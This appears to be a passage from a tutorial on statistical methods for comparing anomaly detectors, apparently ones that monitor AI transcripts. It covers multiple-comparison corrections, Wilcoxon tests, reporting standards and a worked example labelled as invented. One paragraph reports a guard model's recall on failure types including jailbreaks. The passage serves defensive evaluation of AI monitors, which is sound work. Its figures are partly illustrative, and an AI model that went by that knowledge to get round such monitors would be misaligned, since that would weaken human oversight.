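These corrections require counting every test that was run. If a developer tried 30 layers, two kinds of probe and three ways of averaging over tokens, there were 180 candidates, even if the paper mentions only the last two. The corrections also don't fix the winner's inflated score, so the evaluator still needs fresh test cases or nested cross-validation. Bates and colleagues mention two earlier proposals for correcting the score of a model chosen by cross-validation, and another for reporting a set of models that is likely to include the best one. When anomalies are rare, a set is often the most realistic result, because several detectors may be too close to tell apart.

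### Comparing detectors on several datasets

Like an interval, a test on one dataset supports a claim only about the population the data came from. A broader claim needs more datasets.

With two to five datasets, Zeng and colleagues recommend running a valid test on each and checking whether the results favour the same detector. With more than five, they recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on one difference per dataset. This test is suitable for separate datasets because they share no cases, but it is invalid for folds.

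The evaluator ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of those that favour A. If the detectors are equally good, each difference is as likely to favour one as the other. With five datasets, the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.06, even if A wins on all five. With six, the minimum is 2/64, or 0.03. Zeng and colleagues warn that power remains low with fewer than ten datasets.

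Feng and colleagues, for example, tested a guard model with and without a Mahalanobis score. Adding the score raised recall on all seven new types of failure, which gives a p-value of 2/128, or 0.016. But the seven results are not fully independent, because each version of the guard used the same threshold for every type of failure. If one version's threshold happened to be slightly too low, its recall would rise on all seven. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the gain, which ranged from 1.8 points on insecure code to 18.4 on jailbreaks.

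An evaluator should report the difference between the detectors on each dataset separately, because pooling all the transcripts would make the largest dataset dominate the result. Separate results are especially important when detectors do well on some datasets and no better than chance on others.

### Reporting the comparison

A reader should be able to recalculate the test from the report. Zeng and colleagues ask researchers to state the number of folds and repeats, the exact test, whether it was one-sided or two-sided, and how many values went into it. The number of values matters because an evaluator who runs five folds 100 times could test either the 500 fold differences or the 100 per-repeat averages, and using the averages in the corrected t-test produces too many false positives.

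For the invented evaluation, the scores would be:

| Fold | Anomalous / normal | A's AUROC | B's AUROC | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 792 | 0.860 | 0.838 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 8 / 792 | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 8 / 792 | 0.970 | 0.945 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 8 / 792 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 8 / 792 | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.018 |
| Mean | 40 / 3,960 in total | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.015 |

The comparison would be:

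| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Design | Stratified five-fold cross-validation, one run, same folds for both detectors |
| Detectors tried | Two |
| Difference in AUROC | 0.015 (95% interval −0.003 to 0.033) |
| Test of AUROC | Corrected t-test on five fold differences, two-sided, p = 0.08 |
| Anomalies caught | A 32 of 40, B 29 of 40; A alone 5, B alone 2 |
| Difference in recall | 7.5 points (approximate 95% interval −5 to 20) |
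| Test of recall | Exact McNemar test, two-sided, p = 0.45; treats the 40 anomalies as independent |
| Conclusion | "A scored higher than B in this evaluation, but the data do not establish which detector is better. They are compatible with a small advantage for B and with an AUROC advantage of up to 0.033 for A." |

The evaluator shouldn't conclude that the detectors perform equally well, because a p-value above 0.05 isn't evidence of equality. To support that claim, the evaluator would have to decide before the test the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then show that the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit. A and B would meet a limit of 0.04 in AUROC, but not one of 5 percentage points in recall, because A's recall could be as much as 20 points higher.
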